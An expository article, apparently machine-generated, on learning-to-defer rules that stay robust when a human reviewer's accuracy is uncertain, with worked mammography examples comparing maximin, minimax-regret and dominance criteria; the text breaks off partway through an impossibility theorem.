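# Minimax and robust deferral when the human reviewer's accuracy is uncertain

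## What a deferral rule is and what a worst-case rule protects against

In deferral, an AI system decides some cases itself and passes the rest to a human reviewer. The deferral rule is the function that determines which cases go to the reviewer. A hospital might let a model clear the easy scans and send the others to a radiologist. Online platforms filter obvious violations automatically and leave the remaining posts to moderators. Since 2017, computer scientists have developed ways to learn such rules from data, an approach called learning to defer. Most of their methods assume that the reviewer's accuracy stays the same as in the training records.

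Minimax and robust deferral drop that assumption. The designer specifies a set of possible reviewers and looks for a rule that performs well even with the least favourable of them ("minimax" is short for minimising the maximum loss). A rule that guards against many reviewers tends to be less accurate with the one the designer expected, and this lost accuracy is called the "price of robustness". How much accuracy is lost depends largely on which reviewers are in the set.

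### Deferral rules, error profiles and team accuracy

Breast screening makes a good running example. *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, describes how a team led by Sarah Verboom at Radboud University Medical Center in the Netherlands tested deferral on 41,469 past mammography exams. For each exam, the model estimated the probability of malignancy and how uncertain that probability was. When the uncertainty was low, the model alone decided whether to recall the woman for further tests. Two radiologists read the remaining exams, as they would normally read every exam. The team set its thresholds on half of the data and tested them on the other half. In the test half, the model alone decided 38% of exams, and the rates of recall (23.6 per 1,000 exams, against 23.9 when two radiologists read every exam)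 and cancer detection (6.6 against 6.7) hardly changed.

This rule uses only the model's uncertainty, but the decision should depend on whether the model or the radiologist is more likely to be right on that scan. Allegretto, in *Hybrid AI reading shows success in breast cancer screening*, quotes Verboom as saying that radiologists also made more mistakes on the exams where the AI was more uncertain. So a high uncertainty score does not by itself mean that the radiologist will do better.

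With a single radiologist, the comparison needs three functions of x, where x stands for everything that the model receives about a case:

- a(x), the chance that the model's answer is right;
- h(x), the chance that the reviewer's answer is right;
- r(x), the deferral rule, which gives the probability, from 0 to 1, that the case goes to the reviewer.

The function h is the error profile of the reviewer, whom most papers call the "expert". A single overall accuracy figure cannot replace it, because people and models are often good at different things. In *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist*, a study of liver scans, radiologists were better at diagnosing cirrhosis and the model at early fibrosis. A reviewer may also have information the model lacks, such as the result of a physical examination. In that case h(x) averages over the extra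 information, because the rule depends only on x.

Team accuracy is the share of all cases that end in a correct decision, whoever makes it:

A(r, h) = E[(1 − r(x)) a(x) + r(x) h(x)]

Here E is the average over the cases that come in. Collecting the terms in r(x) gives

A(r, h) = E[a(x)] + E[r(x) (h(x) − a(x))]

The first term is the model's accuracy on its own, which does not depend on r. Each case contributes separately to the second term, so the best rule sets r(x) to 1 where h(x) is greater than a(x), to 0 where h(x) is smaller, and to either value at a tie. This is the tailored rule for the profile h, and its team accuracy is E[max(a(x), h(x))]. A radiologist who is less accurate than the model overall still raises team accuracy if h(x) is above a(x) on some scans. If a review also carries a penalty c(x), in the same units as accuracy, the rule defers only when h(x) − c(x) exceeds a(x).

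### Learning the rule from one reviewer's past answers

In rejection learning, which preceded learning to defer, a model abstains when its confidence is too low, and each abstention carries a fixed penalty. In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) replaced that penalty with the actual loss of the next decision-maker. They also proved that rejection learning is the special case in which this loss is the same on every example. In their illustration, a model that detects melanoma does poorly on the non-pigmented kind. Rejection learning would pass those cases to a doctor, but the model should keep them if the doctor is even worse at them. They treat the human decision-maker as "a fixed, unknown black-box" who may be biased or inconsistent. The algorithm has to learn that person's profile from examples, but the profile does not change.

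Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, gave the problem the form that most later work uses. The data are past cases, each with an input x, a true answer y and the reviewer's answer m. The deferral loss counts one error whenever the model decides and is wrong, and one whenever the reviewer decides and is wrong:

L(f, r) = E[(1 − r(x)) 1{f(x) ≠ y} + r(x) 1{m ≠ y}]

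where f is the classifier and 1{...} equals 1 if the statement in the braces is true and 0 if not. This loss is 1 minus team accuracy. Mozannar and Sontag proved that its minimum has the classifier pick the most probable answer and the rule defer when the reviewer's chance of being right is at least as high as the probability of that answer. That is the comparison of h(x) with a(x) again, now with a(x) equal to the largest of the class probabilities p(y | x).

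The obvious way to estimate the rule is to train one model on the true answers and another to predict whether the reviewer will be right, then compare their outputs. The alternative is to minimise the deferral loss directly, but this is hard in practice. A tiny change in a network's parameters usually changes no decisions, so the error count is flat between jumps and gradient descent has no slope to follow. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2025), in *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing*, call direct minimisation intractable for most model classes for this reason. Researchers therefore minimise a surrogate loss, a smooth objective that replaces the error count.

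Mozannar and Sontag's surrogate works as follows. The network produces one score for each possible answer and one more for "defer", and a softmax turns the scores into positive numbers q that sum to 1. On each past case the loss is

−log q(y) − 1{m = y} log q(defer)

The first term pushes up the score of the true answer. The second pushes up the score for deferring, but only on cases that the reviewer got right. Given unlimited data and a flexible enough network, the minimum is at

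q(y) = p(y | x) / (1 + h(x)) and q(defer) = h(x) / (1 + h(x))

The denominators are the same, so "defer" scores highest exactly when h(x) exceeds a(x), and minimising the smooth objective recovers the tailored rule. A surrogate is Bayes-consistent if minimising it also minimises the true deferral loss. Mozannar and Sontag's was the first such surrogate for problems with more than two classes.

The guarantee assumes a model class that can represent any function. *Bayes-Consistent Losses for Adaptive Inference in Classification* (2026) recounts a later result of Mozannar and colleagues: with linear models, Bayes-consistent surrogates can miss a good classifier and rule even when a pair with zero error exists. Estimating h(x) itself, and not just deciding whether to defer, is also a problem. Solving the expression above for h(x) gives q(defer) / (1 − q(defer)), but a trained network can put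 q(defer) above one half, which makes the estimated probability larger than 1. Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer*, trace this to the denominator that classes and reviewers share, and propose a loss with a separate output for each reviewer, whose optimum is exactly h(x). The problem matters more for worst-case rules than for tailored ones, because a set of possible reviewers often starts from an estimate of h with a margin around it, and a decision to defer or not doesn't provide that estimate.

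In one-stage training, the developer trains the classifier and the rule together, as with Mozannar and Sontag's loss. In two-stage training, the developer trains the classifier as usual, freezes it, and then fits only the rule. *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral* (2025) describes two-stage training as crucial in practice for many applications.

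One-stage training has an advantage when the classifier is too simple to handle every case well, because it can fit the classifier to the cases the reviewer gets wrong. Mozannar and Sontag simulated two groups of cases, with a linear classifier and a reviewer who was good at one group. Over 200 trials, their method beat separately trained models by an average of 6.39 percentage points of team accuracy, but only when it gave zero weight to cases the reviewer got right when fitting the classifier. With half or full weight on those cases, the method only matched the separately trained models.

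So the gain came from a classifier that had never learned the reviewer's cases. If a new reviewer is weak on those cases, neither the classifier nor the reviewer can handle them, and changing the deferral rule does not help. After two-stage training, a(x) does not depend on the reviewer, so a new reviewer requires only a new r. The formula for A(r, h), with a(x) held fixed, describes the situation after two-stage training.

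### Why the profile may be unknown at deployment

A wrong guess about the reviewer's accuracy does harm only on cases where the assumed and true values of h(x) lie on opposite sides of a(x). On those cases the rule makes the wrong choice, and the team loses accuracy equal to the gap between the true h(x) and a(x). A small error on a common kind of case where reviewer and model are close can therefore do more harm than a large error that leaves the choice unchanged.

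The most common source of such mistakes is a shortage of labelled reviews. In the Dutch data, screening detected a cancer in 332 of the 41,469 exams. At that rate, a new radiologist would have to read about 5,000 exams before the records held 40 cancers, which is not many for estimating a profile over different kinds of tumour. Mozannar and Sontag tested a milder shortage on small photographs, with a simulated reviewer whose answers followed those of an average human annotator. They had the reviewer's answers for 5,000 images and only true labels for another 50,000. Predicting where the reviewer would err and using those predictions to fill in the missing answers gave a team accuracy of 96.29%. Comparing two separately trained models gave 95.09%, about the same as the reviewer alone (95.22%). *Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations* (2025) uses as few as 20 labelled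 examples per reviewer and comes close to the results with complete labels. However, its reviewers are synthetic, and each is perfectly accurate on a fixed set of classes, which is a far easier pattern to learn than a radiologist's.

Staff turnover also makes the reviewer's accuracy uncertain. The records may describe someone who has left, or five people when only one is on duty. Madras and colleagues suggested training on data from many decision-makers, arguing that people's errors follow common trends. This yields a profile of the typical reviewer, who may differ from the person on duty. The same person's accuracy can also change. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites radiologists who cleared healthy women less reliably late in the morning than early in the morning.

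The records can also mislead, no matter how many there are. Mou and colleagues note that once a deferral rule is running, the reviewer's correctness can be observed only on the cases the rule sends to the reviewer. Those cases are not a random sample. When a radiologist clears a scan, there is usually no biopsy to confirm it, so the true answer may be missing in the very cases where it would reveal an error.

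*Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026), a paper on decision-making with incomplete evidence, separates the two kinds of ignorance. Statistical imprecision comes from a finite sample and vanishes as the sample grows. An identification problem, such as missing outcomes, remains even in an infinite sample, because every new batch of data has the same gaps. A range of plausible profiles that is wide because there are few reviews will therefore shrink as reviews accumulate, but one that is wide because the records are biased will stay wide until somebody collects better data.

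### Four criteria for choosing a rule

The uncertainty set U contains every error profile that the designer considers possible. It might contain the profiles of two named radiologists, every profile within five percentage points of an estimate, or every profile consistent with the records. *Econometrics For Decision Making* (Manski, 2019) sets out the standard ways of choosing an action when the true state of the world lies somewhere in such a set, building on the statistical decision theory that Abraham Wald developed in the 1930s and 1940s. In deferral, the action is the rule r and the state is the profile h.

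If the designer can put a credible probability distribution π on U, a prior, the natural choice is the rule with the highest average team accuracy:

max over r of ∫ A(r, h) dπ(h)

Team accuracy is linear in h, so this average equals the team accuracy for the mean profile, and the tailored rule for that mean maximizes it. The remaining criteria are for designers who do not have a prior they trust.

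The maximin rule has the highest team accuracy in its worst case over the set:

max over r of min over h in U of A(r, h)

Because error is 1 minus accuracy, this is the same as minimax on error. It protects against the worst reviewer in absolute terms, and it can be very cautious. If U includes a reviewer who is no better than the model on any kind of case, no rule can guarantee more than E[a(x)], which never deferring already achieves.

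The minimax regret rule makes the largest shortfall from the best rule for the true profile as small as possible:

min over r of max over h in U of [max over r′ of A(r′, h) − A(r, h)]

The quantity in the brackets is the regret. For deferral, it is the average over all incoming cases of (1 − r(x)) (h(x) − a(x)) where the reviewer is better and r(x) (a(x) − h(x)) where the model is better. Regret therefore rises in the same way when a rule keeps a scan that the radiologist would have read better and when it passes on a scan that the model would have read better. Maximin lacks this symmetry because it is based only on the accuracy achieved with the worst reviewer and leaves out what a better reviewer could have added.

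Dominance over a baseline asks that the rule do at least as well as a fixed fallback r₀ for every member of the set, and better for at least one:

A(r, h) ≥ A(r₀, h) for all h in U, with > for some h in U

The fallback might be the model working alone (r₀ = 0 everywhere) or the radiologist reading everything (r₀ = 1). *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (Byun and Wilder, 2026) uses this criterion with the roles reversed, for a person who is unsure how good the AI is and whose fallback is to ignore it. Dominance tests each rule against the fallback but doesn't rank the rules, so many rules may pass, or none.

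Manski thinks there is no clearly best way to choose among actions that no other action dominates. The choice of criterion then depends partly on what the designer would most regret. A hospital that must never fall below its present standard has reason to require a rule that dominates present practice, even if a minimax-regret rule might do better on some days.

### An unknown reviewer and an altered scan

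All four criteria vary h for a given scan. Other work keeps the reviewer fixed and considers the worst case over all inputs close to x. Tampering or a faulty scanner may alter the image, so that the system receives x′ instead of x. The rule then computes r(x′), which can send the case to the wrong place, and the model's answer can change too. *Towards Robust Human–AI Decision-Making via Learning-to-Defer* (Montreuil, 2026) develops attacks and defences for deferral in this setting. Neither kind of protection replaces the other; for example, a rule that tampering cannot change may still send every difficult scan to a radiologist who is bad at reading them.

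If the mix of patients changes, the tailored rule remains the best one as long as a(x) and h(x) stay the same for each kind of scan, because it chooses case by case. For example, if more young women with dense breasts come for screening, their scans get more weight in the average A(r, h), but the best choice for each scan stays the same. The rule can stop being the best when the relationship between a scan's appearance and the disease present changes, because a(x) and h(x) may then both shift at once.

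## Two possible reviewers: the worst-case rule worked out

How hard it is to find the maximin rule depends on the shape of the uncertainty set. The easy case is a rectangular set. Here the designer has a lower bound ℓ(x) and an upper bound u(x) on the reviewer's accuracy for each kind of case, and every profile between the bounds counts as possible:

U = {h : ℓ(x) ≤ h(x) ≤ u(x) for every x}

With two kinds of scan, the possible pairs of accuracies fill a rectangle, because the radiologist's accuracy on one kind does not constrain their accuracy on the other. The rectangle therefore includes the pair in which both accuracies are at their lower bounds.

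The radiologist whose accuracy is ℓ(x) on every scan is the worst one for every rule. In the formula for team accuracy, h(x) is multiplied by r(x), and r(x) is never negative, so lowering h(x) can never raise the total. The designer can therefore treat ℓ as the true profile, defer where ℓ(x) is greater than a(x), and let the model decide the rest. This guarantees a team accuracy of at least E[max(a(x), ℓ(x))]. The upper bound doesn't affect the rule. If the model is right on 80% of a certain kind of scan and the radiologist on between 70% and 95%, the maximin rule never defers on such a scan, and it still wouldn't if the upper bound were 100%.

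### A short list of reviewers

A hospital may instead know that one of a few named radiologists will be on duty. The set then contains K profiles, h₁ to h_K, and usually none of them is the worst everywhere. Which radiologist gives the lowest team accuracy depends on the rule, so the designer cannot pick the worst profile and then tailor the rule to it.

The way round this is to allow mixtures. Give each reviewer a weight w_k, with weights that are not negative and sum to 1, and let

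h_w(x) = w₁h₁(x) + … + w_K h_K(x)

This is the profile of a reviewer drawn at random from the list with those probabilities. Team accuracy is linear in h, so A(r, h_w) is the weighted average of the team's accuracies with the individual reviewers. An average cannot be lower than its smallest term, so adding the mixtures to the set does not change any rule's worst case.

Team accuracy is now linear in the rule r and also in the weights w. Both range over closed, convex sets, because r(x) may take any value from 0 to 1. Under these conditions the minimax theorem allows the maximum and the minimum to change places:

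max over r of min over w of A(r, h_w) = min over w of max over r of A(r, h_w) = min over w of E[max(a(x), h_w(x))]

The last expression uses the fact that the best rule against a fixed mixture is the tailored rule for its profile. The weights w* that minimise this expression form the least favourable mixture. A maximin rule has to be a best rule against that mixture, so it defers a case when h_w*(x) is above a(x) and keeps it when h_w*(x) is below a(x). When the two are equal, any r(x) is optimal against the mixture, but the designer has to choose r(x) so that no reviewer brings the team below the guaranteed accuracy. This may require a value strictly between 0 and 1, which means deferring some of the tied cases at random. Every reviewer with a positive weight in w* then gives the team exactly the guaranteed accuracy, and the others give at least that much.

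The University of St Andrews' biography of Abraham Wald credits him with the principle of minimising the maximum risk and the idea of a least favourable prior. It adds that opinions differ on how much the principle owed to John von Neumann's 1928 work on games.

For a finite number of case types, a standard linear program finds the rule. Let type j make up a share p_j of all cases, and write a_j, h_kj and r_j for the model's accuracy, reviewer k's accuracy and the deferral probability on that type. Then:

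maximise t

subject to Σ_j p_j [a_j + r_j (h_kj − a_j)] ≥ t for every reviewer k,

and 0 ≤ r_j ≤ 1 for every type j

Each of the K accuracy constraints requires the team's accuracy with one of the possible reviewers to be at least t, and the solver maximises t. The dual values that solvers report for these constraints are the weights w*. Some optimal solution always has at most K − 1 of the r_j strictly between 0 and 1, so with two possible radiologists the hospital needs to randomise on at most one type of scan.

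The program takes the profiles as given. Hanashiro and Jaillet (2023), in *Distribution-Dependent Rates for Multi-Distribution Learning*, study the version in which the decision-maker has to sample. In their simplest strategy, applied to deferral, each of k reviewers reads the same number of cases whose true answers are on file. The designer computes the accuracy of each of l candidate rules with each reviewer, then picks the rule whose lowest accuracy is highest. Once the samples are large enough to tell the rules apart, the expected shortfall from the best worst-case accuracy is at most on the order of √(k log(kl) / T), where T is the total number of reviews. Doubling the number of reviewers therefore a little more than doubles the reviews needed for the same precision, while doubling the number of candidate rules adds far fewer.

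A search of preprints found no published maximin rule over a set of reviewer error profiles, although the derivation uses only standard tools. The nearest match comes from research on game-playing agents. In *A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork*, Villin, Kleine Buening and Dimitrakakis (2025) train an agent to cooperate with partners it has never met. An imagined opponent chooses the probability of meeting each partner in a finite set, and they look for the policy with the highest worst-case score. They also use the minimax theorem as we do here, to show that it doesn't matter whether the policy or the probabilities are chosen first.

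Other worst-case rules for human-AI teams take the worst case over something other than the reviewer's accuracy. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) and *Confounding-Robust Policy Improvement with Human-AI Teams* (2023), the uncertainty comes from outcomes or influences missing from the records. *Towards Unbiased and Accurate Deferral to Multiple Experts* (Keswani, Lease and Kenthapadi, 2021) minimises the worst loss across groups of the people being judged, such as speakers of different dialects.

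### Two radiologists with opposite strengths

The following example is the author's own calculation, with invented numbers. Half of all scans show dense breast tissue and half show fatty tissue. The model is right on 80% of each. Reviewer 1 is right on 95% of the dense scans and 70% of the fatty ones, and reviewer 2 on 70% of the dense and 95% of the fatty. One of them will be on duty, and the designer doesn't know which. Writing r_D and r_F for the share of dense and fatty scans that the rule defers, team accuracy in per cent is

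80 + 7.5 r_D − 5 r_F with reviewer 1, and

80 − 5 r_D + 7.5 r_F with reviewer 2

The rule tailored to reviewer 1 defers every dense scan and no fatty one. Its accuracy is 87.5% if reviewer 1 is on duty and 75% if reviewer 2 is, which is worse than the model alone. Deferring everything gives 82.5% with either reviewer. No rule can guarantee more, because the lower of its two accuracies cannot exceed their average, which is 80 + 1.25 (r_D + r_F) and at most 82.5. The maximin rule therefore defers everything, which is 5 points less accurate than the tailored rule when reviewer 1 is on duty.

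Whether that loss is worth accepting depends on how likely reviewer 1 is. If reviewer 1 has probability w, tailoring averages 87.5w + 75(1 − w), which exceeds 82.5 only when w is above 0.6. A designer who gives reviewer 1 a 55% chance and cares about average accuracy should still defer everything, even though reviewer 1 is the more likely of the two.

The same threshold appears in the least favourable mixture. At equal weights the mixed profile is 82.5% on both kinds of scan, which beats the model on both, so the best rule against it defers everything. Deferring everything remains a best rule for any weight on reviewer 1 from 0.4 to 0.6, and every mixture in this range is least favourable. At exactly 0.6 the mixed profile is 85% on dense scans and 80% on fatty ones, so it ties with the model on fatty scans. Against this mixture, tailoring to reviewer 1 does as well on average as deferring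 everything, but its accuracy still drops to 75% if the actual reviewer is reviewer 2. Finding a least favourable mixture and choosing a best response to it is therefore not always enough. Villin and colleagues make the same point about worst-case distributions over partners.

The designer can also use a range of probabilities instead of a single one or none. In 1989 Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that a person whose preferences satisfy a short list of axioms ranks actions by their lowest expected utility over a closed, convex set of probability distributions. If the set contains every possible distribution over the two radiologists, this is the maximin rule, but the staff rota might narrow the set. If the designer is sure that the probability of reviewer 1 being on duty is between 0.65 and 0.9, tailoring to reviewer 1 averages at least 83.1%, more than deferring everything can give. If the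 range is 0.5 to 0.9, its lower end is below the threshold, and deferring everything is again the cautious choice.

Under one of their axioms, uncertainty aversion, if a person is indifferent between two actions, a mixture of the two must be at least as good as either. The example shows the appeal of this axiom. Tailoring the rule to either reviewer guarantees only 75%. Tossing a coin between the two tailored rules for every scan gives 81.25% whoever is on duty, because the worse result of one rule is always averaged with the better result of the other.

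The maximin rule in this example does not need to randomise, but it would if reviewer 2 were right on 65% of dense scans instead of 70%. No rule without randomisation could then guarantee more than the model's own 80%, and deferring everything would only equal it. Deferring all the fatty scans and a randomly chosen five-sixths of the dense ones would give 81.25% with either reviewer. The least favourable mixture gives the two reviewers equal weight, and its average accuracy on dense scans is exactly 80%, the same as the model's. Deferring dense scans and leaving them to the model are therefore equally accurate under that mixture, so these are the scans the rule has to split between the reviewer and the model.

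In *Delegation without Priors*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) find larger gains from randomising in a related problem, where a company headquarters sets limits on a local manager's investment. The manager knows the market better but always wants to invest more than headquarters would. Headquarters has no probabilities for market conditions, and its loss is the squared distance between the actual investment and the ideal one, which lies between 0 and 1. When the manager wants to invest half a unit too much, the best rule without randomising has a worst-case loss of 1/4. Headquarters can reduce this to 3/16 by randomising, with a one-third chance of fixing the investment at 1/4 and a two-thirds chance of letting the manager choose anything from 1/2 to 1. The fixed investment does badly in strong markets and the manager's choice does badly in weak ones, so mixing them evens out the losses. A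 radiologist presumably doesn't share the manager's bias towards one kind of decision, but randomising hedges against the worst case in the same way.

### The same numbers as a rectangle

Suppose the designer still has the accuracy figures but no longer knows which ones belong to the same profile. A radiologist's accuracy could then be anywhere from 70% to 95% on dense scans and anywhere in the same range on fatty ones. This new set of possible profiles is the rectangular hull of the original pair, the smallest rectangular set that contains both. Separate error margins for each kind of scan would produce a set of this shape.

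The lower bound is now 70% on both kinds of scan, below the model's 80%, so the maximin rule never defers. The guarantee falls from 82.5% to 80%.

Minimax regret gives another answer. Take one kind of scan on which the model's accuracy a lies between the bounds. The regret is (1 − r)(u − a) if the reviewer turns out to be at the upper bound, and r(a − ℓ) if at the lower bound. Deferring more lowers the former and raises the latter, so the larger of the two is smallest where they are equal:

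r = (u − a) / (u − ℓ)

Here that is 15/25, so the rule defers 60% of both the dense and the fatty scans. The regret is 6 points on each kind of scan and overall. Unlike the maximin rule, this rule depends on the upper bound on the reviewer's accuracy. If no reviewer could be right on more than 85% of scans, it would defer only a third of them.

The table gives team accuracy in per cent and regret in percentage points for four rules. One column is for a reviewer who is 70% accurate on both kinds of scan, and another is for a reviewer who is 95% accurate on both. These are two corners that the rectangle adds to the original pair of reviewers.

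| Rule | Reviewer 1 | Reviewer 2 | 70% on both | 95% on both | Largest regret, pair | Largest regret, rectangle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never defer | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 7.5 | 15 |
| Tailored to reviewer 1 | 87.5 | 75 | 75 | 87.5 | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| Defer everything | 82.5 | 82.5 | 70 | 95 | 5 | 10 |
| Defer 60% of each | 81.5 | 81.5 | 74 | 89 | 6 | 6 |
| Best rule for that reviewer | 87.5 | 87.5 | 80 | 95 | 0 | 0 |

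For the original pair, maximin and minimax regret both give the rule of deferring everything. Manski notes that the two criteria coincide in special cases, and this is one of them. The best possible accuracy is 87.5% with either radiologist, so regret is 87.5 minus accuracy, and minimizing the largest regret is the same as maximizing the lowest accuracy. The same holds in the headquarters problem, because a fully informed headquarters would have no loss in any market. In the rectangle, the best possible accuracy ranges from 80% to 95%, and the two criteria give different rules.

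The maximin answer changed because of one corner of the rectangle, a radiologist who is right on 70% of both kinds of scan. That radiologist is neither of the original two, nor any mixture of them. Reviewer 1, reviewer 2 and all their mixtures average 82.5% over the two kinds, so a weakness on dense scans always comes with a strength on fatty ones. Deferring everything therefore achieves exactly that average, whichever of them reads the scans. The rectangle keeps the accuracy range for each kind of scan but drops the link between them, so deferring everything could mean handing every scan to someone worse than the model.

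Results on delegation also depend on such links. He and colleagues allow any probability distribution over market conditions. Their best rule sets a default investment, forbids a band of amounts just above it and sometimes allows free choice within a range beyond the band. They contrast this with earlier work in which headquarters knows the mean of the distribution, and the best rule is an interval of permitted amounts or a random choice among such intervals.

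### Does maximin collapse into never deferring?

The rectangle illustrates a common objection to maximin, which is that it leads to ignoring the uncertain source altogether. Che, Li and Luo (2026) avoid the criterion for this reason in *Learning Against Nature*, which studies someone who has to form a belief from signals of unknown quality. In the worst case the signals are pure noise, so a maximin learner disregards the data, however much there is. In deferral, maximin likewise ignores the reviewer if even one possible reviewer is no better than the model on any kind of case.

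If a radiologist who is right 70% of the time really might be on duty, the maximin rule works as intended. Sending that radiologist any scan lowers accuracy, and 80% is the highest accuracy anyone can guarantee. The objection is valid when the uncertainty set includes reviewers whom nobody seriously expects, as a rectangular set easily can.

One reply is to change the criterion to minimax regret. He and colleagues trace the idea of regret to Savage (1951), in *The Theory of Statistical Decision*, and to later work by John Milnor. Under this criterion, never deferring can incur up to 15 points of regret in the rectangle. Che and colleagues get a similar compromise in their setting. Suppose a yes-or-no question starts at even odds, and a single signal that is right between 50% and 100% of the time points to yes. A maximin learner's belief stays at one half, while minimax regret sets it at three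 quarters, midway between the right beliefs for pure noise and for a perfect signal.

The compromise has two drawbacks. In the rectangle, the 60% rule can lower the team's accuracy to 74%, 6 points below the model alone, so a hospital that must never fall below the model's accuracy cannot use it. Che and colleagues also find that when the signals are informative, their learner reaches the truth, but its error shrinks like e^(−C√n) as the number of signals n grows, far more slowly than for someone who knows the quality of the signals.

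A bad reviewer still matters under minimax regret. Villin and colleagues point out that partners with whom every policy scores equally badly cause no regret, so they drop out of the problem. In deferral, the equivalent is a reviewer exactly as accurate as the model on everything. A reviewer who is worse than the model still causes regret whenever the rule defers. In the example, minimax regret defers only 60% of scans because of the corner at 70% on both; without that corner, it would defer all of them.

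Villin and colleagues also compared the two criteria in a three-round prisoner's dilemma with nine known partner strategies, where they could compute everything exactly. The maximin policy had the highest worst-case score, 3.00 against 2.26 for minimax regret. But its largest regret was higher, at 9.00 against 3.79, and its average score was lower, at 7.69 against 8.23. It was optimized almost entirely for a partner who always defects, and it responded poorly to one who cooperates. Villin and colleagues suggest that another policy could have the same worst-case score and do better elsewhere. The maximin criterion alone gives no reason to look for such a policy, so a designer who finds several maximin rules should at least discard any that another rule dominates.

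In their cooking game, where two players prepare and deliver soup together, maximin did much better than minimax regret. With the training partners, its worst-case score was 225 against 144, and its average was 267 against 232. With new partners, the worst-case scores were almost equal, at 66 and 65. The possible partners were all of some use, so preparing for the worst of them still taught the agent to cook. The size of the advantage is harder to interpret, because a policy trained to maximise the average over the training partners reached only 210 on that average, well below the maximin policy. Its training had evidently stopped short of the best solution, so part of the difference between maximin and minimax regret may come from how easily each method trains.

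A hospital may also find minimax regret hard to explain to patients, because the 60% rule can treat two identical scans differently at random. If the designer rules out randomisation by requiring r to be 0 or 1 on each kind of scan, minimax regret on the rectangle defers everything, and the largest regret rises from 6 points to 10.

The other reply is to keep maximin but narrow the set of possible reviewers. Suppose the hospital in the example keeps the range of 70% to 95% for each kind of scan but also knows that any radiologist on its staff is right on at least 82.5% of scans overall. This rules out the corner of the rectangle where accuracy is 70% on both kinds. Deferring everything now guarantees 82.5%, as it did for the original pair, so the maximin rule again defers everything. An overall accuracy figure cannot show which scans to defer, but here it restores the link between the two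 accuracies that the rectangle had lost. More generally, if m is the lowest overall accuracy the hospital considers possible, the maximin rule in this example defers everything when m is above 80% and nothing when m is below 80%.

The choice of which profiles to remove matters. Sturt (2026), in *The Value of Human Expertise*, proposes using trust in past decisions to rule out possibilities. A parent company wants to improve the range of products in a local shop but has too little sales data to know what customers prefer. It believes the shop manager chose well, so it discards every model of demand under which some other range would have earned far more. In a numerical example, discarding these models makes a robust plan useful where it had been too cautious.

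The same cut would not help with the rectangle of radiologists. It removes reviewers with whom the best rule would do very well, such as the one who is right on 95% of everything. It keeps the worst-case reviewer, who is right on 70% of both kinds of scan, because the best rule for that person reaches only 80%. By Sturt's main theorem, when the worst case of each policy is a convex problem, the cut can raise the guarantee by at most the gap between the max-min and min-max values. Deferral rules that are allowed to randomise have no such gap, so the cut cannot raise their guarantee. There can be a gap when randomising is not allowed. In the variant where reviewer 2 is right on 65% of dense scans, the best non-randomised rule guarantees 80% and the min-max value is 81.25%, so the cut could add up to 1.25 points.

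Sturt's way of presenting the choice does carry over. The company sees what each plan guarantees under every possible bound and then decides which bounds are credible, so it doesn't have to commit to one bound. A hospital could do the same with the reviewer's lowest overall accuracy, m. Never deferring guarantees 80% whatever m is. Deferring everything guarantees m, and deferring 60% of each kind of scan guarantees 80 + 0.6 (m − 80), which is 83% if m is 85% and 77% if m is 75%.

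## Guarantees against every possible reviewer: an impossibility theorem

If a hospital knows nothing about its future radiologist, the uncertainty set includes a reviewer who is wrong on every scan, and the maximin rule never defers. *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2024) makes the more favorable assumption that the model and the reviewer each state a probability for every case and that both sets of probabilities are right on average. Even then, almost no fixed rule that draws on both parties is guaranteed to be at least as accurate as the less accurate of the two.

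### The setting and the theorem

Each case has a yes-or-no answer y, say 1 for cancer and 0 for no cancer. There are n parties, human or machine, and party i gives the probability P_i(x) that y = 1. The theorem assumes that every party is calibrated:

Pr[y = 1 | P_i(x) = p] = p for every probability p that the party uses

When a calibrated radiologist gives scans a 30% chance of showing cancer, exactly 30% of them do. Calibration does not imply skill, because a forecaster who gives the overall frequency every time is perfectly calibrated but no help in telling cases apart, as Guo, Li and Mu (2026) point out in *Robust Aggregation of Calibrated Forecasts*. A calibrated party acting alone answers yes when its forecast P_i(x) is above one half and no when it is below, so its accuracy is the average of max(P_i(x), 1 − P_i(x)).

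A collaboration setting is a population of cases with their true answers, together with n calibrated predictors. The uncertainty set contains every such setting, so nothing limits how the parties' errors coincide. A collaboration strategy C is a fixed function that turns the n probabilities into a yes or a no. It might round their average, take a majority vote or follow the most confident party. Peng and colleagues call a strategy reliable if

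acc_C(S) ≥ min over i of acc_i(S) for every setting S

This is a low bar: a team with an excellent model and a poor radiologist clears it by doing as well as the radiologist.

The theorem is that every reliable deterministic strategy in effect follows the same party k all the time. Whenever all the probabilities lie strictly between 0 and 1, the strategy gives party k's answer. (If p_k is exactly one half, it may give either answer, but always the same one.)

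The theorem also determines when a rule can dominate a baseline over this set. A rule that never does worse than the model alone is reliable, because the model's accuracy is never below the lower of the two parties' accuracies. Such a rule must therefore follow the model on every scan, except where one of the parties is certain.

### A rule that does worse than both parties

The numbers below are invented, but they follow the construction in the proof. There are 64 scans, and six of them show cancer.

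| Scans | Truth | Model's probability | Radiologist's probability | More confident party's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | cancer | 0.6 | 0.1 | healthy |
| 2 | healthy | 0.6 | 0 | healthy |
| 27 | healthy | 0 | 0.1 | healthy |
| 3 | cancer | 0.1 | 0.6 | healthy |
| 2 | healthy | 0 | 0.6 | healthy |
| 27 | healthy | 0.1 | 0 | healthy |

The model assigns a cancer probability of 0.6 to five scans, three of them cancers, and 0.1 to thirty scans, three of them cancers. The 29 scans at 0 are all healthy, so the model is calibrated. The radiologist's figures mirror the model's. Alone, each finds three cancers and raises two false alarms, so each is correct on 59 of the 64 scans, or 92.2%.

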